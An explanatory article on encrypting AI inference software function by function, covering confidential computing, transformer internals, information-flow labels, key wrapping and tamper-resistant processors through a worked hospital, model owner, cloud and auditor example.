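# Encrypting AI software function by function so that only authorised parties can read its internal values

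## Who can see inside a running AI system

Function-level encryption for AI allows only people or organisations with the right cryptographic keys to read each part of an AI system's software and the values that pass between the parts. An AI system is a chain of functions. The first turns text into numbers, others transform those numbers, and the last turns the result back into text. On an ordinary computer, whoever runs the machine can read everything that passes along the chain. Function-level encryption divides the chain into compartments of one or a few functions and protects each compartment with its own keys.

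A running AI system's internal values can be exposed because computers usually decrypt data to process it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, distinguishes three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit on a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Encryption is now routine for data at rest and in transit, so a thief with a stolen disk or a tapped cable gets only ciphertext, the unreadable form that encryption produces. Data in use is harder to protect because a program that adds two numbers ordinarily needs the two numbers. In the cloud, data usually stays encrypted in storage and on the network, and the system decrypts it for processing, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report for the US standards agency NIST. In *confidential computing*,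 the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) warns that unauthorised people may read or change data during that time.

Many people and programs can see inside a running AI system. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists as possible intruders the other applications on the machine, its operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), system administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. Most of them are there for legitimate reasons. The operator, who controls the machines on which a model runs, can read a customer's data in memory using the access that comes with the job, without any hacking skills.

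### From prompt to reply

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It generates text by repeating this prediction, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and the largest models have trillions.

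The network first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, which is a row of numbers from the embedding matrix. This matrix is part of the weights and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Anyone who has the matrix can turn these vectors back into tokens about as easily.

The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), which transform them. Each layer receives one vector per token and returns one of the same length, which was 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer. The vectors passed between layers are the model's hidden states. Each layer has two main steps. A step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately.

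Attention lets a model connect words that stand far apart. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" has to draw on the vector for "chicken". To arrange this, the layer multiplies each token's vector x by three weight matrices and gets three shorter vectors:

q = x · W_Q (the query), k = x · W_K (the key), v = x · W_V (the value)

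It then compares the query of the current token i with the key of each token j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

where d_k is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and the layer adds up the value vectors in those proportions. The vocabulary is unlucky for a subject about encryption: an attention key has nothing to do with a cryptographic key. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition. Softmax is an exception, and so is one step in the feedforward network, and both cause trouble for methods that compute on encrypted numbers.

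To process each new token, the software needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. It stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text and often reaches gigabytes. After the last layer, the software multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token.

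The model's internal state consists of its hidden states and cache. To a human eye these are long lists of decimals, but Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, reconstructed users' prompts from the cache. They also observe that services typically encrypt the connection to the user, yet almost always process, store and move the cache between machines in plaintext, because encrypting so much data would slow replies too much.

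### A hospital, a model owner, a cloud and an auditor

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise a patient's record. The company that owns the model, the model owner, spent a lot on training it and does not share the weights. The model runs on a cloud operator's machines. An outside auditor wants a safety score for each exchange, a single number that estimates how likely the reply is to cause harm.

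Four functions do the work. *Embed* turns the prompt into vectors, *run layers* passes them through the stack and fills the cache, *decode* turns the final vectors into the reply, and *score* computes the safety score from the hidden states and the reply. (Since the model writes one token at a time, the first three run in a loop.) Five values matter:

| Value | Source | Functions that use it | Who needs to read it |
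|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Hospital | Embed | Hospital |
| Weights | Model owner | Embed, run layers, decode | Model owner |
| Hidden states, with the cache | Embed, run layers | Run layers, decode, score | Nobody |
| Reply | Decode | Score | Hospital |
| Safety score | Score | None | Auditor |

The cloud operator is not listed in the last column, but in an ordinary deployment it can read the value in every row. The hospital encrypts the prompt in transit and the model owner encrypts the weight file on disk, but the program decrypts both when it starts work. From then on, all five values are in the memory of the operator's machines. Bartock and colleagues document a prototype in a similar setting. It runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data in a cloud, with hardware protection for the memory.

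Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes what three of these parties want. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner, here the hospital, wants the same for its inputs and outputs. The service provider wants to be able to assure both that it cannot read their secrets, with good reason, since a company that cannot read its customers' data has less to leak and is accountable for less. But according to the white paper, the computation itself needs full access to inputs, weights and outputs, so some software has to work with all of them without any single party being able to read them all.

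The auditor needs to know that the right code computed the score from the right values, but it doesn't need to see the patient's record or the weights. There seems to be real demand for both auditing and technical secrecy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society to list the ten most important areas for AI security. Confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to secure data while it is being processed, came fourth, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells such audits, so the ranking is better read as evidence of interest in the field than as a neutral measurement.

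When a design relies on the processor to keep the operator out, the hardware maker becomes a fifth party, because it has to vouch for the processor.

The hidden states are the hardest of the five values to assign. They depend on both the hospital's prompt and the owner's weights, so both parties have a claim to keep them secret, and neither can safely let the other decide who can read them. The safety score poses a milder form of this problem because it depends on the patient's record, and the hospital has to accept that the score tells the auditor a little about that record.

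The risks also depend on who runs the model. If the model owner runs it in its own data centre, the owner is also the operator, so the weights are safe but the owner can read the prompt. If the hospital installs the model on its own premises, the prompt is safe and the weights are exposed to the hospital. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this kind of installation among the reasons for keeping a model confidential while it runs. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that the owner may also want to keep the weights from its own staff, starting with the first stage of training.

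### Permissions and keys

Organisations have long controlled who may read what, mostly through permissions. A guide to securing AI systems from the research institute RAND recommends role-based access control, where a user's role determines what they may open. It also recommends encryption for stored data and data in transit, and key-based protection for data during processing. The guide treats access control and these protections as complementary, and they are, but they fail in different ways.

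A permission is an entry in a list that software checks before releasing data. Anyone who can edit the list can add a name to it, and anyone who can read the software's memory directly can get the data without being on the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud operator may bar its staff from logging in to customers' machines and still have a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces through which staff can shut services down, duplicate them or change their security policies. In the hospital's case, a rule that the auditor may read only the safety score restricts the auditor but not the cloud's administrators.

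If the software encrypts the reply so that only the hospital's key opens it, an administrator who overrides the rule can still copy the file, delete it or assign it to another user, but cannot read the reply. This protection holds as long as the administrator does not have the key and cannot obtain it.

That condition takes some care to meet, as an example from *AgentCrypt* (2025), a system for AI agents that exchange private data, illustrates. It uses identity-based encryption, in which any string of text can serve as a public key. The scheme has four steps:

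1. Setup creates a master public key and a master secret key.
2. Extract takes the master secret key and a string, and produces the private key for that string.
3. Encrypt takes the master public key, a string and a message, and produces a ciphertext.
4. Decrypt opens the ciphertext with the matching private key, and otherwise returns an error.

*AgentCrypt* uses policy roles as the strings, so a sender could encrypt a message to "safety auditor" and only holders of that role's key could open it. Access then depends on a key instead of an entry in an administrator's list. But whoever holds the master secret key can produce the key for any role, so the scheme restrains the cloud operator only if someone else issues the keys. If the operator also ran the key service, the hospital would again have an administrator who can override everything.

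In an AI system, the rightful holder of a key is often a program. The functions *run layers* and *decode* must work with the weights, even though the hospital, the cloud and the auditor must not read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one arrangement in which a key service releases a decryption key only to an enclave, a region that the processor shields from the operating system and the operator. The hardware must first provide signed evidence of the code running inside the enclave. The release rule is a policy, and the hospital and the model owner would want to know who can change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an alternative, which is generating the keys inside the enclave.

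### "Secure by design"

Advocates of such systems often describe them as secure by design, but the phrase's official meaning is much broader than encryption. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with American and foreign partners, applies it to technology products "built in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to reach devices, data or connected infrastructure. Manufacturers should first assess the likely threats, then include protections in the product's blueprint and invest in security at every layer, which they cannot "bolt on" later. The first edition appeared in April 2023, and CISA (2023) announced that the expanded October edition also covered makers of AI software and models. The guidance has three principles for manufacturers, which are to take ownership of their customers' security, to be radically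 transparent and accountable, and to lead from the top. The agencies expect that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities.

This definition doesn't require a manufacturer to encrypt individual functions, and it mainly addresses malicious outsiders. A cloud service could meet it in full while its own administrators could still read the patient's record. However, the guidance recommends a threat model tailored to each product, and including the operator in that model leads to function-level encryption. Joint guidelines of November 2023 for providers of AI systems, on the site of the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), come closer to addressing the hospital's worry. They urge providers to follow secure-by-design principles and aim for systems that work "without revealing sensitive data to unauthorised parties". Whoever designs the system decides whether the operator counts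 as an unauthorised party.

### A field without one name

Function-level encryption for AI has no single standard name, and the meanings of related terms are unsettled. The Confidential Computing Consortium found that some writers use "privacy-preserving computation" for one technique, others for two, and others for every way of protecting data in use. "Confidential computing" has a more settled meaning, which the consortium limits to computation in protected hardware that can prove what it is running. The consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that confidential computing is not a single control, and that its benefits grow as an organisation builds it more deeply into its software.

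Three mechanisms can limit who sees inside a running AI system. Labels mark each value with the parties that may read it, so that software can check where the value goes. Per-function keys encrypt each compartment's code and values separately. Enclaves let a program work on decrypted data in memory that the operator cannot read.

Homomorphic encryption computes on ciphertexts without decrypting them. In *Cerium* (2025), a system for running AI models this way, the user encrypts a query, and the query and everything derived from it stay secret even if the server's hardware and software can't be trusted. The server holds the weights in plaintext, so such a system would protect the hospital's queries but not the weights of a model owner on a rented cloud. The other obstacle has been the amount of computation required. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique not yet usable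 at the scale of AI inference. *Cerium*, which followed that December, is an attempt to make it practical by spreading the work over many graphics processors.

Multi-party computation splits the data and the work among several participants, so that none of them sees the others' inputs. The methods that need the least computation scramble values with noise or secret rearrangements. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025) compares several of these approaches and proposes equivariant encryption, which disguises selected internal values of a model to save computing time. Despite its name, equivariant encryption is a scrambling method.

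Designers often have reason to combine mechanisms. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, homomorphic encryption keeps data secret but cannot by itself show that the server performed the right operations, whereas an enclave protects both the data and the code. The consortium expects combinations of mechanisms to be more secure but generally slower.

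## Marking each value with the parties allowed to read it

Before anyone can encrypt the hospital's system function by function, its designers must specify, in a form software can check, who may read each value. Programming-language researchers have worked on this since the 1970s, at first to guard against bugs. Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, wanted to protect each part of a program from mistakes in the others, and argued that a program full of bugs is as dangerous to the code around it as a malicious one.

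### Sealed values

Morris imagined a function called Createseal that any programmer could use. Each call returns a new pair of functions, Seal and Unseal, that belong together. Seal turns a value x into a sealed object, which other code can store or pass along. Any attempt to look inside causes an error, except with the matching Unseal:

Unseal(Seal(x)) = x

Morris applies this to a set of routines for handling intervals, which they store as pairs of numbers with the smaller one first. If only these routines can use Seal and Unseal, no other code can read the numbers. Other code also can't pass in a pair in the wrong order, because Unseal rejects anything that Seal did not produce. Morris calls these two benefits limited access and authentication, and a programmer can have either one without the other. If everyone can use Seal but only a few programs can use Unseal, anyone can send those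 programs a secret, but there is no guarantee about what they receive. Public-key encryption works the same way. If Seal is private and Unseal is public, the seal proves where a value came from but doesn't hide it, like a digital signature.

These seals don't encrypt anything, so they hold only while the programming language enforces them. *Relating Cryptography and Polymorphism* (Pierce and Sumii, 2000) compares encryption with type abstraction, a feature of many languages that hides how a module represents its data. In the paper's example, a module holds the secret integers 1, 2 and 3 and offers one function, which tests whether one of them is divisible by another. Outside code can't distinguish this module from one that holds 2, 4 and 6, because every test gives the same answer. The compiler checks that outside code uses the integers only through that function. But if the program writes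 them to a file or sends them over a network, the compiler's checks no longer protect them, and anyone who obtains the data can read them. Encrypted integers stay secret there too, as long as the keys stay secret and the cipher is strong.

Pierce and Sumii hoped that programmers could write with abstract types and then translate the result into encryption without losing security. They assumed perfect encryption, though they knew of no cryptosystem that had been proved to provide it. They later reported in errata that a central definition was circular, and that fixing it made their language much less expressive. They had also conjectured that programs which look identical to outsiders under type abstraction would still look identical after the translation. Devriese, Patrignani and Piessens refuted this in 2018. A compiler that replaces language rules with encryption therefore needs its own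 security proof.

### Owners, readers and the empty intersection

Ordinary access control decides whether a program may read a value, but does little to control what the program does with it afterwards. Information flow control tracks the value as it moves and changes. Older versions relied on one authority to classify the data and one trusted party to release it, but the hospital and the model owner have nobody to fill those roles. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), Myers and Liskov proposed a model for parties that distrust each other. They described it more fully in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000).

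In their model a label is a set of policies. Each policy names the party that set it, called its owner, and the readers that this party allows:

{o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}

Here o1 allows r1 and r2, while o2 allows r2 and r3. The program has to obey both policies, so only r2 may read the value. When a function f combines two values x and y, the result carries the policies of both:

label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

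readers(f(x, y)) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

As a result, labels collect policies while the set of permitted readers shrinks or stays the same. In the hospital's system, with H for the hospital, M for the model owner and A for the auditor, the labels work out as follows:

| Value | Label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | {H: H} | Hospital |
| Weights | {M: M} | Model owner |
| Hidden states, with the cache | {H: H; M: M} | Nobody |
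| Reply, as computed | {H: H; M: M} | Nobody |
| Reply, after M adds H | {H: H; M: M, H} | Hospital |
| Safety score, as computed | {H: H; M: M} | Nobody |
| Safety score, after H and M add A | {H: H, A; M: M, A} | Auditor |

The hidden states carry the policies of both the prompt and the weights. The two sets of readers have no member in common, so nobody may read the hidden states. Software can still use them, because in Myers and Liskov's model a value is released only when it leaves the system.

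When a designer turns these labels into keys, the software can encrypt a stored value that has permitted readers and give each of them a wrapped copy of the key. The hidden states have no permitted reader, but *run layers* still has to compute with them.

The reply inherits the same two policies, so at first the hospital isn't allowed to read the summary of its own patient's record. The model owner has to declassify the summary by adding the hospital to the owner's policy. The hospital can't do this itself, since each party may weaken only the policies it has set. The auditor can read the safety score only if both the hospital and the model owner agree to release it.

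Myers and Liskov give an example with the same structure. Bob wants to prepare a tax form with a program called WebTax, which uses a secret database belonging to the firm that distributes it. Bob doesn't want the program to leak his finances, and the firm doesn't want Bob to get the database. The finished form inevitably reveals a little about the database, and Bob could learn more by requesting many forms and comparing them. Myers and Liskov answer that the firm can charge more for each form than the leaked information is worth. A model owner that charges for each reply could do the same, although it would have to know what its leaked information is worth.

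Parties in the model can also be groups or roles. A doctor might act for the hospital and read the reply in its name. But the basic model delegates either all of a party's powers or none, so the doctor could also declassify patient records. Myers and Liskov suggest splitting the "acts for" relation in two, so that someone can read for the hospital without being able to declassify for it.

### How an "if" statement leaks a secret

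Labels also have to follow information that no instruction copies. Suppose that *diabetic* is a secret true-or-false value from the patient's record and *flag* is a variable that anyone may read:

if diabetic then flag := 1 else flag := 0

Neither assignment to *flag* uses the patient's record, but anyone who reads *flag* learns whether the patient is diabetic, because the secret value of *diabetic* determined which assignment ran. A label checker prevents this leak by treating everything inside the branches as dependent on the condition. Since *diabetic* is secret, the checker rejects any assignment there to a public variable.

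The property that such checks aim for is called noninterference. It requires that changing the secret inputs never changes anything an outsider can observe. For a program P with a public input p, and any two secret inputs s and s′:

public output of P(s, p) = public output of P(s′, p)

The program above fails this test, since changing *diabetic* changes *flag*. Strict noninterference would also rule out the hospital's whole service, because changing the weights would usually change the reply the hospital gets. According to Myers and Liskov, every practical system of this kind therefore lets someone relax the restrictions. With declassification, the system guarantees only that outsiders learn nothing about the secrets beyond what the parties chose to release.

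Myers built these rules into Jif, an extension of Java. Programmers annotate their code with labels, and the compiler checks most of the flows before the program runs. These checks don't slow the program down, and they avoid the risk that a failed check at run time can reveal something about the data. If two modules pass separately, they are also safe together, provided each uses the other according to its declared labels. In software made of many compartments, one party can therefore replace a function without rechecking all the others.

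Branches cause more trouble when a server computes on encrypted values. Mitchell, Sharma and colleagues (2012), in *Information-flow control for programming on encrypted data*, point out that the operator can watch which path a program takes. If a secret decides the path, encrypting the variables doesn't help. The server therefore has to compute both branches and combine them. With x encrypted as 1 for true or 0 for false, the statement

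if x then y := 4 else y := 5

becomes

y := x · 4 + (1 − x) · 5

The server does the same multiplications and additions in either case, and the result is an encrypted 4 or 5. Loops are harder to handle, because the number of repetitions could reveal a secret and there may be infinitely many possible paths. Mitchell and colleagues' language therefore rejects a program that calculates the factorial of a secret number by calling itself until the number reaches zero. It also forbids declassifying a value inside a secret branch, since revealing the value would show which branch the program took.

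### From labels to cryptography

The language labels each value public or secret. Programmers write and test ordinary-looking code, then run the same code either with homomorphic encryption on one server or with secrets split among several. Mitchell and colleagues proved that server operators who follow the protocol but study everything they see learn nothing beyond what the program reveals. Their main example checks whether the sender of an email is on a user's private list of trusted contacts. It compares 160-bit scrambled forms of two addresses by counting the bits that differ, and a count of zero means a match. The loop always runs 160 times, so its length reveals nothing about the addresses.

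Two labels are too few for the hospital's system, where two parties have secrets to keep from each other. *WYSTERIA* (Rastogi, Hammer and Hicks, 2014) instead attaches the names of parties to values. Code can use a value marked for Alice if it runs on her machine or in a joint computation that includes her. The paper's first program finds which of two millionaires, Alice and Bob, is richer. Each reads in their own wealth locally, and a block marked as secure compares the two numbers. WYSTERIA translates that block into a circuit of simple logical operations and runs it with a multi-party protocol. Programs can also carry hidden intermediate results from one secure block to the next. A language model would need something similar for its cache, which has to be kept from one token to the next.

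In Wysteria the programmer decides which steps are secure. *Viaduct* (Acay, Recto and colleagues, 2021) leaves that choice to the compiler. Its labels record who may read a value and who may influence it. The compiler works out how much authority each step requires, then looks for the most efficient protocol that provides at least that much. In its version of the millionaires' problem, Alice and Bob compare the lowest wealth each has ever had. Finding Alice's minimum involves only her data, so Viaduct runs that step on her machine without any cryptography. The comparison involves both parties' secrets, so it runs under a multi-party protocol. A relatively efficient one is enough if, according to the labels, each party trusts the other's machine to run the program correctly. Otherwise the compiler has to choose a protocol that withstands cheating.

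A second program gives Alice five attempts to guess Bob's secret number. Neither trusts the other's machine, so Viaduct makes Bob commit to the number at the start. With each answer, Bob must then send a cryptographic proof that the answer is correct, and the proof reveals nothing else about the number. Programmers must label the machines and mark every deliberate change to what others may read or trust, and the compiler infers the remaining labels. In Acay and colleagues' tests, programs with only the required labels compiled to the same result as fully labelled ones.

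Some policies can't be expressed by marking individual values. *Taype* (Ye and Delaware, 2023) gives the example of a rule that lets a computation reveal either a patient's identity or their medical data, but not both. In earlier languages, including Wysteria and Viaduct, the programmer has to enforce such a rule wherever the code touches a record. The Taype language keeps the rule separate from the program. For instance, a programmer writes an ordinary search through a list, and the parties separately agree to reveal only that the list has at most five entries. The compiled program then hides the list's exact length and where the search found a match. Revealing the exact length would make the program faster, and the parties can switch to that policy without rewriting the search.

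A program runs faster when less of it uses cryptography. Rastogi and colleagues cite earlier work by Kerschbaum on finding the median of two parties' combined data, where protecting only the comparisons made the computation up to 30 times faster than protecting everything. Their own experiments reproduced the gains others had reported from mixing local and secure steps. The hospital could expect a much smaller gain, because almost no step in its program depends on one party's secrets alone. *Embed* combines the prompt with the weights at the start, and every later function works on the result.

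The programs in this research are also tiny by the standards of AI. *An Array Intermediate Language for Mixed Cryptography* (Ding, Acay and Myers, 2024) describes a successor to part of Viaduct that represents computations as operations on whole arrays of numbers. Cryptographic protocols usually require a circuit of fixed size, and writing out every repetition of a loop makes that circuit enormous. Arrays keep the program compact and make it easier to run many operations at once. They also suit neural networks better than the earlier forms did, since a neural network consists largely of array arithmetic. But the paper's example is a biometric service that compares 20 measurements from a client with 1,000 stored records. This involves 20,000 numbers, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. Ding and colleagues report no running times, and they had not yet built the step that divides a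 program into large blocks for the cryptography.

### What the labels depend on

Labels alone don't stop an operator from reading the machine's memory directly. Myers and Liskov assume that the hardware and operating system are trustworthy and that users can be reliably identified. They acknowledge that Bob could steal the database if WebTax ran on a computer he fully controlled. They also have to trust the compiler, though they would prefer to trust a smaller program that verifies its output.

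Compilers that produce cryptography reduce the need to trust the machine, but an error in the compiler or in its description of a protocol can still expose a secret. *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (2024) notes that systems such as Wysteria and Viaduct generally came without formal proofs of security. Viaduct's developers have since supplied one in *Secure Synthesis of Distributed Cryptographic Applications (Technical Report)* (2024). Ding and colleagues explain that the proof assumes the labels describe each cryptographic protocol accurately. If a developer adds a protocol to Viaduct and overstates its strength, the compiler will assign that protocol secrets it can't protect. Viaduct also assumes that attackers can't measure time, and it lets them halt the program whenever they like.

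Such compilers could also target protected hardware. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (2026) addresses how to divide programs between enclaves and ordinary memory using LLVM, a widely used compiler framework.

A compiler cannot check whether a declassification is wise. If the hospital mistakenly adds the auditor to its policy on the prompt, every check will pass and the auditor will be able to read the patient's record. Reviewers can at least find these decisions, because they are explicit statements in the source code.

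### Compartments inside AI companies

AI companies have a related problem with their own secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July, examine how a company could protect the know-how behind its models, such as an efficient training method. This knowledge is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company can't lock it away like a file of weights. They make compartments the central principle of five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it:

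| Level | Attackers it should stop | Separation between compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Informal sharing with those who need to know |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Documented compartments, enforced by software |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in most standard operations | Separate encryption keys |
| 5 | The most capable states in most top-priority operations | Physically isolated facilities and separate staff |

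The levels are based on expert judgement and a review of the literature, not on trials of companies that adopted them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, the team's leader decides to share only a summary. At level 3, the two teams work in compartments with the codewords ALPINE and SUMMIT, and the company's software logs the transfer and raises an alert because this is the first transfer between them.

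Level 4 is closest to the label model. Two people from ALPINE have to approve the summary, and a secured system re-encrypts it from ALPINE's keys to SUMMIT's. This is declassification by the party that owns the secret. The operating system then tags any file that Dr. Chen derives from the summary and restricts where it can go, much as a computed value inherits the labels of its inputs. An attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server could read the summary but would learn nothing from ALPINE's encrypted files, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that such an attacker would learn nothing about ALPINE at all. At level 5, two people watch as the summary is carried between isolated facilities on removable media, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE.

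The burden increases with each level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to impose noticeable constraints on daily work, and levels 4 and 5 to change how an organisation operates. Even at those levels, staff can give secrets away in conversation.

These compartments are much coarser than single functions. One sample boundary separates research prototypes from production systems, and another separates methods for running models efficiently from details of the infrastructure they run on. The code for *embed*, *run layers*, *decode* and *score* could all fall on the same side of both boundaries. Level 4 encrypts each compartment's stored data and backups with separate keys, so an employee cleared for the compartment holding these four functions could open all of them.

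## Encrypting each function and handing out its keys

To enforce the labels against an operator who can read the machine's disks and memory, the hospital's designers can turn them into keys. The basic construction has six steps:

1. Cut the program into functions, here *embed*, *run layers*, *decode* and *score*.
2. Generate a random data key for each function's code and another for each value that passes between functions.
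3. Encrypt the code and the stored values under these keys.
4. Wrap each data key for every party or function that may use it. Wrapping means encrypting the data key under the recipient's own key.
5. When the program calls a function, unwrap the data keys for its code and inputs, decrypt both and run the function.
6. Encrypt the output under its own data key, wrap that key for the permitted readers, and erase everything decrypted from memory.

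For a value v with data key K, and a party p with a public and a private key, this gives:

ciphertext C = Encrypt(K, v)

wrapped key W_p = Wrap(public key of p, K)

v = Decrypt(Unwrap(private key of p, W_p), C)

With two layers of keys, the model owner can admit another reader by wrapping the data key for them, without re-encrypting the weights. A data key is typically 32 bytes long, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

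With five values and four parties (the hospital, the model owner, the cloud operator and the auditor), the system could contain 5 × 4 = 20 wrapped keys, but the policy requires only four. The hospital gets the keys to the prompt and the reply, the model owner gets the key to the weights, and the auditor gets the key to the safety score. The operator gets none, and no party gets a key to the hidden states.

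Each of the four functions also needs keys to open two of the five values, which adds eight wrapped keys. Because *score* has no key to the weights, a bug in it can't expose the weight file. But these eight keys are much harder to protect than the other four. The hospital can keep its private key on its own premises, whereas *run layers* executes on the operator's machine and needs its key there.

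### Code, weights and computed values

An encrypted model contains three separate secrets: the code, the weights and the values that the code computes from them. Opinions differ on whether the code needs to be hidden. *Securing machine learning models* (Goss, Jackson and Skryzalin, 2020), a report from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, treats a model's description as harmless until someone combines it with the parameters. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper, the model owner wants to hide the architecture too.

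Encrypting the code of *run layers* doesn't protect the weights, which the program loads from a separate file, and encrypting the weight file doesn't protect the hidden states, which don't exist until the program runs. Exposed values can also reveal the weights. Each layer computes its queries as q = x · W_Q, so an operator who sees both x and q can find W_Q by solving linear equations. If x has 512 numbers, 512 pairs with linearly independent x are enough to recover the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. Each token supplies one pair, and a two-page patient record has more than 512 tokens.

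### Programs that decrypt themselves

One way to supply a function with its key is to build the key into the program. Collberg (2014), in *Man-At-The-End*, a set of lecture slides named after an attacker who controls the machine, compares several versions of this idea. Tools called packers encrypt a whole program and decrypt it when it starts, after which an attacker can copy it from memory. A program can instead decrypt each function just before calling it and encrypt it again afterwards. In one of Collberg's examples, the program combines every byte b of a function with the number 99 using exclusive or (⊕), an operation that undoes itself when repeated:

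(b ⊕ 99) ⊕ 99 = b

An attacker who finds the 99 can decrypt the function too. A more elaborate scheme therefore stores no key at all and computes one from the program's own code. If the hospital's software worked this way, its main routine would call *run layers* as follows:

1. The main routine computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of its own code and uses it as the key to decrypt *run layers*.
2. *Run layers* starts and encrypts the main routine, using a hash of its own code as the key.
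3. When it has finished, *run layers* decrypts the main routine.
4. The main routine encrypts *run layers* again.

At most two functions are readable at once. If someone tampers with an instruction in the main routine, the hash changes and *run layers* decrypts to nonsense.

If two functions call the same third function, neither caller's code can serve as the key by itself. A handout from the University of Arizona solves this by having the functions that call those two decrypt the third, with a key that combines the two callers' encrypted code. If functions call each other in a circle, the whole circle stays decrypted. Programs that keep rewriting themselves are also slow, because the processor has to discard instructions it has already prepared. For a reply of 500 tokens, the hospital's software would decrypt and re-encrypt *embed*, *run layers* and *decode* 500 times each.

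An operator can defeat the scheme with some effort. In Collberg's attack, the operator runs the program inside an emulator, software that imitates a processor and can print every instruction it executes. The operator then removes the decryption steps from the printout, which leaves the original code. The values are even easier to capture, because the scheme encrypts only code and leaves the prompt and the hidden states unencrypted in memory.

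Designers of copy protection have long assumed an attacker of this kind. *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, which tries to hide a cipher's key inside the software that uses it, assumes the attacker can trace execution, read intermediate results and keys in memory, and change results partway through. It aims only to make the key hard to extract. An attacker can still decrypt with the installed software, but may have to use that particular copy, and the paper describes this as a gain. Goss and colleagues assume that a cloud administrator has similar powers and can run a model on chosen inputs while watching its memory. They conclude that non-cryptographic disguises can't stop a determined adversary.

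### A processor that holds the keys

The operator has a harder time if the keys never leave the processor. *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software* (Lie, Thekkath and colleagues, 2000) describes such a processor, designed to combat software piracy. It is called XOM, for "execute only memory", because a user can run a program but can't read its instructions or data. The design trusts only the processor chip and assumes that an attacker may control both the operating system and the memory chips.

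Each XOM processor contains a private key, and its public key is available to anyone. A software company encrypts its program under a symmetric key, called the session key, and encrypts that key with the public key of the customer's processor, so the program runs only on that chip. When the program starts, the processor decrypts the session key and records it in an internal table under an identification number. It then tags every value the program produces with that number. If a different program or the operating system tries to read one of those values, the tags don't match and the processor raises an error.

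Values stay unencrypted inside the chip, where the tags protect them. When a value moves to main memory, the processor encrypts it under its owner's key and adds a hash that depends on both the value and its memory address. An attacker who writes made-up ciphertext into memory can't produce a matching hash. Copying valid ciphertext to another address also fails, because the hash doesn't match the new address. But an attacker can record an encrypted value and later put it back at the same address, which is called a replay attack. The 2000 design gave no strong protection against this, because preventing it in general would have required the processor to store a current key for every value in memory.

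The operating system also has to interrupt programs and save their registers, the small slots that hold the values a processor is working on. XOM lets it save them only in encrypted form. In *Specifying and Verifying Hardware for Tamper-Resistant Software*, Lie, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe a version that changes the register key at every interruption, so that the operating system can restore a saved state at most once. They checked the design with a program that tries every combination of a hostile operating system's actions and compares the results with those of an ideal machine that has no attacker. They found a replay attack on memory and verified a fix. Their check covers a simplified model of the processor and leaves out what an attacker could learn by watching which addresses a program uses.

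XOM also allows individual functions to be encrypted. In the simplest form, most of a program runs unencrypted, and special instructions mark where the processor enters and leaves the few encrypted functions. The programmer must choose those functions so that the unencrypted code reveals nothing important. Lie, Thekkath and colleagues warn that two XOM programs must not share a key, since an attacker could then splice instructions from one into the other.

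However, separate keys make it harder for functions to exchange data. In the 2000 design, a program passes a value to another program by changing the value's tag to public, which lets everyone read it. If *embed* and *run layers* had different keys, *embed* would have to publish the hidden states to pass them on. To keep them secret, *embed* could first encrypt them under a data key that *run layers* can also unwrap, as in the sixth step of the basic construction.

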